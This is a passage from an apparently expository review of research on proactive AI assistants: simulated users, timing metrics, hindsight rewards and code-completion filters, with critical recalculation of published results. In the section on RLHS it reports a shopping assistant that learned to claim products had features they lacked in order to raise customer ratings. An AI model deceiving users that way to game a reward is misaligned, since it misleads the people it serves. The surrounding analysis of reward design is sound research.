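The improvement from 0.140 is less impressive than it looks, because tossing a coin would score far higher. The model chooses only between speaking and staying silent, so doing the opposite of the untrained model every time would score 0.860, assuming that whether the simulated user welcomes a message at a given moment doesn't depend on its wording. That is more than the trained model scored before individual adjustment. If the untrained model almost always made the same choice, always making the other choice would also score about 0.860. One can't tell how much the model learned about timing without knowing how often proposals were welcome.

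The scores also depend heavily on which language model plays the user. Here the trained assistant is the same in each row:

| Model playing the user | Timing score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.875 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.404 | 0.946 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.546 | 0.619 |

GPT-4.1 also generated most of the training data, so the assistant had learned when GPT-4.1, playing a person, would accept an interruption. This probably explains why timing is best in the first row. With Llama as the user, the assistant got the timing wrong more often than right but still received the highest quality ratings.

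Timing and quality improved when the number of training personas rose from 10 to 100, then got slightly worse at 1,000. Five people who checked a sample of the examples rated 92.3% of them at least borderline usable, but gave diversity the lowest of their six scores, 3.21 out of 5. Beyond the first hundred or so, the personas seem to have differed more in their demographic details than in what they wanted from an assistant.

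### Thirty-four real people

Xuan and colleagues also ran a study with 34 people. In the first part, participants read short illustrated scenarios and chose between a message from the personalised assistant and one from a baseline. They preferred the personalised message in 62% of comparisons. However, the assistant had not adapted to these participants, and they knew nothing about the personas behind the messages. The result suggests that the trained assistant writes messages people generally prefer, but doesn't show that it can suit a specific person.

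The second part came closer to testing that. Each participant rated ten proposals, again in illustrated scenarios. The assistant adapted to feedback from one group, stayed the same for another, and alternated for a third. The first group gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than the second, and the third group's ratings mostly fell in between. Each group had only about 11 people, so the team treats these differences as descriptive.

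People and simulated users agreed that the trained assistant's messages were better than the baseline's. Participants' comments also fit the five categories and included complaints that suggestions came too early or took away control. Participants noticed the assistant adapting to them within ten proposals, but this adaptation brought simulated users little reliable benefit. The study couldn't check the timing score because participants were reading scenarios and had no work of their own to interrupt.

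### A simulated user with a phone

In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE), Deepak Nathani and colleagues give the simulated user a phone with nine everyday apps, including email, calendar and shopping. To send a message, the user has to open the messaging app, find the conversation and open it, while the assistant can send one with a direct command. When a new email arrives, the user sees only the beginning of it in a notification, but the assistant sees all of it.

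When the assistant makes a proposal, the simulated user can accept it, reject it, or keep using the phone. The user is instructed to be strict and to reject anything vague. If the user accepts, the assistant carries out the task, and a program checks whether the apps end up in the right state. The benchmark has 143 tasks, and the main results use GPT-5-mini as the user. The assistants are models from 2024 and 2025.

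| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

The user accepted Qwen's proposals nearly as often as GPT-5's, but Qwen completed half as many tasks, so a reward based only on acceptance would hardly distinguish between them.

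The user's third option can show that an offer came too early, which a yes or no would hide. The assistant often reads a whole email and offers to act on it when the user has seen only the notification. With John's email, this would mean offering to book the meeting before the user has read the invitation. The simulated user then tends to ignore the offer and look at the email. This happened with 17.8% of Claude's proposals and 74.7% of Gemma's. Many of these offers might have been accepted a minute later, although in most cases the simulation reached its ten-turn limit before the user decided.

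Every PARE task gives the user a goal that the assistant can help with. The tasks therefore test whether an assistant can wait for the right moment, but not whether it can leave a user alone when they need no help.

### Changing the model that plays the user

Nathani and colleagues repeated the test on 50 tasks with other models as the user. Each cell below gives the share of proposals accepted, then the share of tasks completed.

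| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8%, 45.5% | 49.5%, 26.0% | 80.0%, 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7%, 37.0% | 34.7%, 25.0% | 77.0%, 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0%, 35.0% | 32.9%, 26.0% | 74.6%, 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6%, 20.0% | 23.9%, 13.5% | 76.4%, 11.5% |

Claude always ranks first for acceptance, whichever model plays the user. The ranking by completed tasks does change, with Gemini 3 Flash third when GPT-5-mini plays the user and clearly first when Qwen does. This contradicts their conclusion that the ranking of the assistants stays the same across user models.

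The differences would matter even more in training. The team suggests using acceptance as part of a reward, with +1 for an accepted proposal, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If a user accepts a proposal with probability $q$ and otherwise rejects it, the expected reward is

$$q-(1-q)=2q-1,$$

so speaking pays whenever $q$ is above one half. With GPT-5-mini as the user, GPT-5's proposals would earn 0.41 on average. With Claude as the user, they would earn −0.31 if the user rejected every proposal it didn't accept. The first simulated user would train the agent to speak more and the second to speak less, and nothing in the simulation shows which of them is more like a person.

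### Do simulated users behave like people?

In *ProPerSim*, ten graduate students read a day of activities for each persona and rated their naturalness 8.25 out of 10 on average. Three graduate students then reviewed the judge's ratings for all 32 personas, covering half an hour in the morning, afternoon and evening, and found 90.54% of the ratings reasonable. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the simulated users rate suggestions about as well as humans.

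That conclusion is too strong because the students reviewed each score together with the judge's explanation, and a fluent explanation can make either a 0 or a 1 seem reasonable. A better test would have had them score the same moments without seeing the judge's score or explanation. Even then, they would be guessing how a fictional person would react, and nobody in the validation received a suggestion in their own home while doing something else.

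A record in the paper's appendix shows what such a check can miss. The interior designer, whose rubric asks for about two suggestions every two or three hours, received 85 between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The summary in his memory describes a productive morning with many suggestions. A real person would probably have switched the assistant off by 10 a.m., but the simulated user has no way to do that and can only keep rating it.

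Several studies from 2026 compare simulated users with people, mostly in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers tended to try another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

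The same study combines behaviour, outcomes and ratings into an index of similarity to people. People compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. ProPerSim's judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored nearly as high, at 74.7, but its ratings of the agent differed from people's by an average of 26% of the scale, while people differed from one another by about 3%. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. Asking a model to act more like a person isn't an easy fix either. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

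Simulated users also represent some people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 online-shopping tasks of varied difficulty. They compared the agent's success with people and with simulated users at each level of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. (Some of this is to be expected, because a task that failed in all five simulated runs may partly have been unlucky.)

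One remedy is to train the simulated user on real conversations. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues did this and found that assistants performed noticeably worse with the more realistic users. Cooperative simulators may therefore have made assistants look better than they were. Zhou, Sun and colleagues are more sceptical. They tested four models specialised in imitating people and found that agents did worse with those too, but attributed this to the models' trouble following complex instructions. One of these models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

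In all these comparisons the person had asked for something, so they don't measure how people react to help they didn't request. The findings on politeness and patience suggest a simulated user will tolerate more interruptions than a real one. However, strict instructions can make a simulated user less tolerant, as when Claude accepted only a quarter to a half of the proposals in PARE. How lenient a simulated user is therefore depends on its instructions and the model behind it, and developers need real people's responses to unrequested help to set the right level.

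### One person or the average person

Checking that a simulator matches people on average may not be enough either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three earlier evaluation methods each detected only five or six of the ten. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users instructed to approve broken work than for normal ones. The team's own method detected all ten, though the team also designed the faults.

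They then compared six simulators with 351 real sessions and found that none was best at everything. A simulated population could resemble real users overall while individual simulated users ignored a requirement or acted out of character. This is a serious problem for a proactive agent because people differ so much in how many suggestions they will accept. In ProPerSim, an interior designer wants up to one an hour, while a customer service worker wants two a day. An assistant trained on their average would make too few suggestions to the designer and too many to the customer service worker. The majority vote among annotators that Lu and colleagues used has the same weakness.

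ProPerSim avoids averaging preferences across users by giving each persona its own rubric. GPT-4o writes the rubrics under instructions to use numbers and avoid contradictions, so the assistant has a consistent target to learn. Real users have no such rubric, and people who misjudge their own preferences, as many did with AI writing drafts, couldn't write an accurate one.

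## ProActor: rewarding an agent for acting early

In ProPerSim, a simulated user judges each suggestion immediately. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) instead checks an agent's proposals against a finished conversation and rewards actions that turned out to be useful later in it. This method doesn't require predicting whether a user would accept a suggestion.

The agent follows a conversation between a professional and a client, such as a customer-service chat or a mortgage call. After each turn, it lists software actions that might be needed, such as pulling up an account or issuing a refund. It fills in the available details and marks each action "pending" if something is still missing or "ready" if the action could go ahead now.

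### Labels from the end of the conversation

A language model labels each turn after reading the whole conversation, including later turns. For each turn, it lists the actions that would have helped and marks whether each was ready. The turns at which an action was ready form its window. Suppose a customer asks for a refund at turn 3 and gives the order number at turn 9, and an employee issues the refund at turn 12. The window for issuing the refund might then run from turn 9 to turn 12.

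A window of acceptable turns suits timing better than a single correct turn because several turns can be equally good. If the labeled turn for a refund is 12, supervised fine-tuning counts a refund at turn 10 as a mistake, even though the agent already had everything it needed. Reinforcement learning can let the agent try different turns and reward it for acting at any turn in the window.

The first dataset, ABCD+, adds these labels to customer-service dialogues that also record what the employees did. Ding and colleagues kept a dialogue only if the annotating model had marked more than 80% of the recorded actions as ready by the time the employee took them, which left 7,042 of 10,042 dialogues. The second dataset contains 968 mortgage consultations with no record of actions, so the team couldn't check its labels in the same way.

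To test whether reading ahead matters, the team also ran the annotating model on the customer-service dialogues without the later turns. It then missed 45.5% of the occasions when an employee pulled up an account, compared with 1.3% when it could read ahead. The number of dialogues good enough to keep fell by 18.6%. Some of this advantage is to be expected, since a model that has read the end of a dialogue will be better at labelling what happened in it. The team did not train an agent on the labels made without reading ahead, so the benefit to the agent is unknown.

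The labels are less accurate than the paper's main figure suggests. The paper reports that 87% of recorded actions were marked ready in time, but its published counts imply that this excludes actions the model failed to label at all. Including them lowers the figure to about 70%. Also, 47% of the windows are for actions that no employee took. Ding and colleagues count these as noise, but they also argue that useful actions aren't limited to those that happened, and a record of what employees did can't show whether an action no one took was unnecessary or met a need they missed.

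### What counts as early, and what counts as a fault

Action consistency (AC) compares the details of each action the agent lists with those of the action of the same name in the labels for that turn. The score is the share of details that match, averaged over all listed actions.

Let $\hat A_t$ be the actions the agent lists at turn $t$, and $W_a$ the window of action $a$. Proactive timing (PT) is the share of listed actions whose window has not yet closed:

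$$\text{PT}=\frac{|\{a\in\hat A_t:\ \text{some turn in } W_a \text{ is at or after } t\}|}{|\hat A_t|}$$

The printed formula for PT covers every listed action, but in the appendix PT covers only actions marked ready. The published scores fit the appendix's version, which the calculations below use.

The fault trigger rate (FTR) is the share of actions marked ready that were never ready at any point in the conversation:

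$$\text{FTR}=\frac{|\{a\in\hat A_t^{\text{ready}}:\ W_a=\varnothing\}|}{|\hat A_t^{\text{ready}}|}$$

Under these definitions, a window has an end but no beginning. If the agent marks the refund as ready at turn 4, before it has the order number, it gets full timing credit because the window closes at turn 12. This isn't a fault, because the refund eventually becomes ready. Marking it as ready at turn 14 would earn no timing credit, but it wouldn't be a fault either.

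All three scores divide by the number of actions the agent listed or marked ready. Failing to list an opportunity therefore doesn't directly lower the scores, and they are undefined at a turn when the agent lists nothing.

### Five to one

The simplest reward that combines these scores is

$$R=F+0.05\,\text{PT}-0.01\,\text{FTR},$$

where $F$ is either average action consistency or the consistency of the best single action. Suppose the agent lists one action and marks it ready:

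| Action | $F$ | PT | FTR | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature: refund at turn 4, without the order number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Timely: refund at turn 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Needless: closing an account nobody wanted closed | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.01 |

The premature refund gets the same reward as the timely one if the labels already list it as pending at turn 4 and the agent's details match. The agent wrote "ready" instead of "pending", but consistency doesn't compare statuses. If the labels don't list the refund yet, $F$ is 0 and the reward is 0.05, still more than the needless action gets.

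An early action earns five times as much as a fault costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an action will be ready now or later in the conversation. Marking it ready changes the expected reward by

$$0.05p-0.01(1-p),$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one sixth. PRISM's gate, with equal costs and a certain need, requires a 50% chance of acceptance before it lets a proposal through.

These two terms may have had little influence, because $F$ can vary by a whole point. On the mortgage data, PT was 0.021 with both terms and 0.026 when the team rewarded only average consistency.

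Premature actions would earn less if windows also had a beginning. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses such windows to evaluate assistants that watch a person do a physical task, such as making coffee, and give spoken guidance. Proactive advice scores 0 before the first sign that it may be needed. The score is 0.3 at that sign, rises to 1 when there is enough evidence, and falls back to 0 when the advice is no longer useful. Three of the researchers rated 474 possible moments for speaking. A simple graded score correlated with their ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.65 for a score that only checked whether the moment was inside the window.

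Better timing windows don't by themselves discourage needless remarks. One version of Zhao and colleagues' assistant offered unprompted advice about 15 times a minute, compared with 1.3 times for the full system. That version received more timing credit (0.119 compared with 0.046), although only 2% of its unprompted remarks were correct and well timed, compared with 7% for the full system.

### Exploring first and penalising later

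Ding and colleagues also tried a reward whose weights change during training:

| Part of training | Consistency | PT | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.8 (best action) | +0.2 | none |
| Middle third | 0.6 (average) | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Final third | 0.6 (average) | none | −0.4 |

The aim is to let the agent try acting early before penalizing faults heavily. On ABCD+, however, the agent's final fault trigger rate was 11.4%, the highest for any reward the team tested on the full dataset, so the later penalty evidently didn't undo the initial encouragement. On the mortgage data, the rate was only 0.4%.

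Another kind of reward comes from a language model judge, which uses a rubric to compare several attempts at the same turn and score each from 0 to 1. The rubric gives a bonus for marking the right action as ready at the earliest relevant turn, and deducts points for needless and missed actions. The judge is given the conversation only up to the current turn, so an agent trained on this reward alone doesn't learn from the hindsight labels. The judge assesses timing rather than whether the user would accept a suggestion, but it could still approve too readily.

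Ding and colleagues found that rubric-based rewards gradually overemphasise timing, while rewards for consistency weaken it. On the mortgage data, the agent trained on the rubric marked 47% of its listed actions as ready and had a consistency of 0.21. The agent trained on average consistency marked 6% as ready and had a consistency of 0.47. The team therefore combined the two rewards, with the rubric's weight rising from zero to 0.3.

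### What the trained agents did

The team trained a compressed version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using GRPO, with four attempts at each turn. They compared it with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and the untrained Qwen model. Each answered directly, reasoned first, or reasoned with a running list of earlier actions. The team also fine-tuned Qwen on the labels.

The table shows some of the ABCD+ results. The last column divides PT by the share of actions marked ready, to estimate how many of those actions were in time (including any that were premature).

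| Agent | AC | PT | FTR | Marked ready | In time, if ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 0.429 | 0.164 | 1.7% | 21% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 0.421 | 0.214 | 4.8% | 31% | 68% |
| Qwen, untrained, direct | 0.295 | 0.224 | 7.7% | 52% | 43% |
| Qwen, untrained, reasoning | 0.423 | 0.184 | 3.1% | 28% | 66% |
| Qwen, all weights fine-tuned on labels | 0.482 | 0.114 | 0.3% | 13% | 88% |
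| ProActor, rubric reward | 0.426 | 0.235 | 7.1% | 55% | 43% |
| ProActor, mixed reward | 0.431 | 0.252 | 10.9% | 52% | 48% |

The two ProActor agents have the highest timing scores largely because they mark so many actions as ready. The rubric-trained agent reasons before it acts, so the natural comparison is the untrained Qwen model with reasoning. Out of every 100 actions listed, training raised the number marked ready from 28 to 55, but the number marked in time rose only from 18 to 23. Most of the other actions the trained agent marked ready were marked after the window had closed. Some of these late marks may be harmless, because the scoring also counts an action as ready if the agent reports that it has already been done.

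The rubric-trained agent's lead in timing is also small. It scored 0.235, compared with 0.224 for untrained Qwen answering directly and 0.227 for untrained Claude using the running list. The 0.235 is an average over the last four checkpoints, which varied by about 0.02.

Ding and colleagues rank the agents by an index that combines consistency and timing, and the rubric-trained agent comes first on ABCD+ with 0.73. However, part of the index rewards an agent simply for marking more actions as ready. Without that component, the rubric-trained agent's score would be about 0.67, and six untrained agents would rank above it, including Qwen with reasoning at about 0.70.

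With average consistency as $F$, the simple weighted reward did surprisingly well in the comparison of rewards, scoring 0.71 on the same kind of index, against 0.72 for the rubric. It also led to fewer faults (5.0% compared with 7.1%) and higher consistency. This result appears only in the appendix, but it is the better evidence for hindsight labels because the agent trained with this reward learned from them directly.

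On the mortgage data, training Qwen with the mixed reward raised consistency from 0.22 to 0.40 and PT from 0.004 to 0.050, compared with the untrained model with reasoning. Untrained Gemini with reasoning still had better timing (PT 0.076) and almost no faults. It ranked first, and the best ProActor agent ranked fourth.

Ding and colleagues argue that a lower fault rate isn't always better, because an agent can avoid faults by hardly ever acting. They therefore dismiss the fully fine-tuned Qwen model as too conservative. Yet about 88% of the actions it marked ready were in time, so many clients might prefer it. Choosing between it and the more active agents requires knowing how much harm a needless interruption does, and neither dataset includes this.

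### Nobody asked the client

Hindsight does have an advantage over an immediate yes, because an assistant can make a customer too optimistic about a purchase without changing how the purchase turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the conversation straight away, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the customer saw a simulated outcome before rating, both satisfaction and real value rose.

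In that experiment, the customer still rated the results of the assistant's own advice. ProActor's labels come from conversations the agent took no part in. They can show that a refund was useful at turn 12, but not what would have happened if the agent had offered it at turn 4. A mortgage client who eventually applied might have hung up if an agent had started the application while the client was still comparing rates.

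The labels also stay close to when employees acted. On average, the annotating model marked an action as ready 2.4 turns before the employee took it, compared with 3.75 turns when the model couldn't read ahead. The team considers the smaller gap more precise. Employees' habits therefore influence when the agent learns to act. Ding and colleagues warn that if some groups of customers received less proactive service in the past, an agent may learn to repeat this.

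Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, also build a reward from hindsight, but make it depend on knowing when to stop. Their agent asks patients about symptoms before recommending medicines. From the rest of each recorded conversation, a language model extracts what the pharmacist went on to find out and whether any questions were still needed. Apart from a term for format and length, the reward is

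$$R=R_s(1+\beta R_a),$$

where $R_s$ is 1 if the agent correctly continues or stops and 0 otherwise, $R_a$ scores the question, and $\beta$ sets how much the question counts. A good question earns nothing once the pharmacist has all the necessary information. Training raised the smaller model's accuracy at stopping from 16% to 93%. Without the reward for stopping, it was 2%. Multiplying the two parts mattered less, since adding them gave 95%.

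Wei and colleagues then ran the agent for four weeks in a live medication service. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in past data from a service staffed by people. The figure doesn't compare the agent with the test's own control group, and a purchase doesn't show whether the patient welcomed the agent's questions.

ProActor has had no such live test. Ding and colleagues describe a procedure in which annotators rather than clients would mark the earliest suitable turn, but they report no results from it. For real use, Ding and colleagues recommend that the agent ask for consent before any irreversible action. Clients' answers to those requests would be the first evidence of whether they welcomed the agent's early proposals.

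## Code completion: what happens when acceptance decides which suggestions appear

ProActor's labels don't include responses from the people the agent would have helped, but code completion tools collect such responses constantly. When a programmer pauses during real work, a tool such as GitHub Copilot predicts the code that will come next and shows it in grey at the cursor, without being asked. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it, and the editor logs the response.

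In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used such logs to work out which suggestions Copilot should hold back. Horvitz was one of the four researchers, and their analysis applies his earlier rule, counting the programmer's time as the only loss.

### Counting the cost in seconds

Let $W$ be the expected time to write a piece of code by hand, $V$ the time to check a suggestion, $E$ the time to correct it after accepting it, $p$ the probability of acceptance, and $\tau$ any time spent waiting for the suggestion to appear. The expected time saved by showing the suggestion is

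$$\delta=W-\big[V+pE+(1-p)W\big]-\tau=p(W-E)-V-\tau.$$

The tool should show the suggestion only if $\delta$ is positive, which means

$$p>\frac{V+\tau}{W-E}.$$

Suppose a function takes 60 seconds to write by hand, and a suggested version appears instantly but takes 10 seconds to check and 10 to correct. The threshold is then 10/(60 − 10), or 20%. If correcting it takes 40 seconds, the threshold rises to 50%. A suggestion with a 35% chance of acceptance is worth showing in the first case but not in the second. PRISM's threshold has a similar form, but a developer chooses the values that go into it, whereas these times could in principle be measured.

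The formula assumes that a rejected suggestion is no help. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, since a programmer can reject a suggestion and still take an idea from it.

In practice, the times were too hard to predict. The team's best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, and they expected writing and correcting times to be even harder to predict. So they kept only $p$ and hid suggestions when it fell below fixed thresholds. They set these thresholds by how often programmers would have rejected the hidden suggestions, not by how much time hiding them would save.

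### Hiding what a programmer would reject

The data came from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft, mostly software engineers and researchers, who wrote Python over two weeks. Copilot showed them 168,807 suggestions, and they accepted about a fifth.

Before Copilot generates a suggestion, the filter uses a small model to estimate the chance of acceptance from the code so far and the recent session, including whether the programmer rejected the last few suggestions. If that estimate is too uncertain to determine whether to show a suggestion, Copilot generates one, and the filter uses a second model that also takes the suggestion into account. This reduces both computation and interruptions.

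Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the fuller model scored the accepted one higher 78% of the time. A model without information about the suggestion did so 63% of the time. The fuller model's accuracy was 81.1%, not much better than the 78.9% from always predicting rejection. A filter can still work with such a model because it only has to find the suggestions most likely to be rejected.

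The team tested the filter on past sessions, in which programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Suggestions hidden | Hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected | Accepted suggestions lost | Acceptance rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.3% | 94.7% | 6% | 28.3% |
| 52.9% | 91.3% | 20% | 38.0% |

Mozannar and colleagues report higher acceptance rates, with an increase of 7.2 points for the milder filter and a rate of 45.6% for the stricter one. Their formula counts too few losses because it applies the error rate only to the accepted suggestions, when it should apply it to everything the filter hides. They did expect 45.6% to be an overestimate. With the stricter filter, the acceptance rate rises by more than two thirds, but programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they wanted.

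Some of what determines acceptance isn't in the logs. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point, such as thinking about their code or looking at documentation. Adding these labels raised prediction accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. The programmers added the labels afterward, when they could already know whether they had accepted, so the labels may partly reflect the outcome being predicted. Even so, the result indicates that the same suggestion in the same file may be welcome or unwelcome depending on what the person is doing.

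### Filters with live users

GitHub put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot. The best public test on live users comes from JetBrains, which makes code editors. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%.

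That fall wasn't statistically significant in groups of 157 to 278 people, but a separate test with about 3,500 users had a similar result. It added a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion at all. Acceptance rose by 2.7% and the share of completed code fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant. Programmers saw fewer bad suggestions, but the tool also wrote less of their code, which the acceptance rate doesn't show.

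Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report a larger gain from a filter that uses only behaviour, such as typing speed, pauses and moves between files. It blocked 35% of requests, and acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Filtering alone could have raised acceptance only to 28.3% (18.4/0.65), even if every blocked suggestion would have been rejected. The rest must have another cause, such as developers becoming more receptive when interrupted less, or a change in who was using the tool. The study compared two periods, and only nine developers used the tool regularly.

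A predictor can also be accurate without any information about the suggestion itself. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with many earlier acceptances. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the surrounding code made no significant difference. The paper's predictor uses twelve measures, mostly of past habits and none of the current suggestion, yet it was right 92% of the time on a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

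A model that predicts acceptance from timing and the user's history, without seeing the suggestion itself, would give an excellent suggestion and a useless one the same score if they appeared at the same moment. It could help decide when to show suggestions, but it couldn't serve as a reward for writing better ones. It could also show fewer good suggestions this week to someone who rejected a lot of poor ones last week.

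### Why the most acceptable suggestion may be a poor one

So far, acceptance has only determined whether a suggestion appears. Mozannar and colleagues also considered using it to choose among several suggestions. One could treat each acceptance as a preference for that suggestion over no suggestion, train a reward model on these preferences, and show the candidate with the highest predicted acceptance.

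They warn that maximising acceptance would favour short suggestions. Suppose the model can write a function of several lines that roughly matches what the programmer wants. The first line is more likely to be right than the whole function, because the whole function is right only if every line is. A system that maximises acceptance would therefore do better to offer only the first line and, by the same reasoning, better still to offer only the first word.

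The 60-second function shows what this can cost. Suppose it has six lines that take 10 seconds each to write.

| | First line only | Whole function |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 90% | 50% |
| Time to write by hand | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Time to check | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time to correct if accepted | 0 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Expected time saved | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 seconds | 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15 seconds |

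Ranking by acceptance picks the first line, although the whole function saves twice as much time.

The comparison changes if the tool goes on to offer the other five lines one by one. If each line saves 7 seconds, the total is 42 seconds, far more than the whole function saves, so short suggestions aren't bad in themselves. But suppose the user also loses 6 seconds to broken concentration with every suggestion. Each line then saves 1 second, or 6 in total, while the whole function saves 9. The better choice depends on how much time each interruption takes, but a ranking by acceptance would choose the single line in both cases.

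Mozannar and colleagues tested the warning on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with correct solutions. They trained a reward model on the Copilot logs that used only the code context and the suggestion. For each problem, they cut off the correct solution after every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol), producing candidates that ranged from a single token to the full solution. None of the candidates contained an error, so the full solution was the best suggestion.

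When the reward model had only the problem description, its top-scoring candidates were spread almost evenly over all lengths, with no preference for short candidates or complete solutions. When the context also included one to three lines of the solution, the top-scoring candidate was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems, compared with about 33 expected from an even spread. For at least 40 problems, the top-scoring candidate was only the first token.

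This is good evidence that the reward model gave fragments higher scores, but weaker evidence about what programmers want. The reward model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot showed, which may already have been short. Programmers also don't seem to welcome very small suggestions. When the team applied their full acceptance predictor to the 21 programmers' sessions, the suggestions it rated least likely to be accepted included single brackets and the endings of half-typed words. The preference for a single token may therefore be partly an error in the reward model, though training would still reinforce it. No programmer saw the chosen fragments, so the test can't show how much time they would have taken.

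GitHub later described the same problem with Copilot in *The road to better completions*. The company had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and found that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". It now also counts how many accepted characters programmers keep, which gives longer suggestions more credit and penalises code that people accept and then delete.

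### Completing only what is predictable

It is also possible to train a completion assistant without any record of acceptance. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, base theirs on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's next action influences what happens later. Let $\ell$ be the text so far, $a$ what the person writes next, and $\ell^+$ the text that eventually follows. Empowerment is the mutual information between $a$ and $\ell^+$, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other:

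$$I(a;\ell^+\mid \ell)\ \le\ H(a\mid \ell).$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of $a$, which measures how unpredictable $a$ is. If the next few words are almost certain, the person decides almost nothing by typing them. The assistant should write those words and stop where the person has a real choice to make, so that their next action matters more.

This determines the length of a suggestion. Ellis and colleagues take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model $\hat\pi$ then estimates the probability of the text that actually follows, and the training example is the longest stretch of $i$ tokens for which

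$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid \ell)<\eta.$$

In other words, the whole stretch must have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$, which is about 80% for the value used in their simulations, $\eta=0.32$. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 50%. The running products are 98%, 95%, 90% and 45%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

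Adding a token to a suggestion can never make it more probable, so choosing the most probable suggestion leads to the shortest one. Ellis and colleagues instead set a minimum probability and choose the longest suggestion that meets it.

The method still relies partly on acceptance, because it assumes that people would accept text they were going to write anyway. (In the experiments, a language model had written the training programs.) Predictability is also an imperfect guide to what matters. A variable's name may be hard to predict but matter little, and a standard setting that is easy to predict may be wrong for this particular program.

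In simulations, a language model played the programmer, and the assistants helped it with competition problems. For two of the three assistant models, cutting an untrained model's suggestions to ten tokens gave about the same acceptance rate as empowerment training, but the simulated programmer solved fewer problems with the shortened suggestions.

Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people work on a Python problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant had the empowerment training, with a much looser threshold ($\eta=4$, or about 6%). The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens.

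| | Empowerment training | No training |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

These figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one. Most people still preferred the trained assistant, which also showed them only a third as much text. A reward that counted accepted suggestions would have favoured the untrained assistant, but the acceptance rate was higher for the trained one.

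The study can't show that empowerment was why people preferred the trained assistant. That assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people might have liked any assistant that did so. A fairer comparison would have been with a model trained on fixed-length stretches of code, which the team used in the simulations but not with people. The shorter suggestions also partly explain why users deleted fewer characters, since there was less to delete.

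This approach inherently limits how well an agent can anticipate needs. The agent can save people from typing what they were about to type, but it won't point out an error they haven't noticed, because they weren't going to write the correction.

### After a commit, or in the middle of a thought

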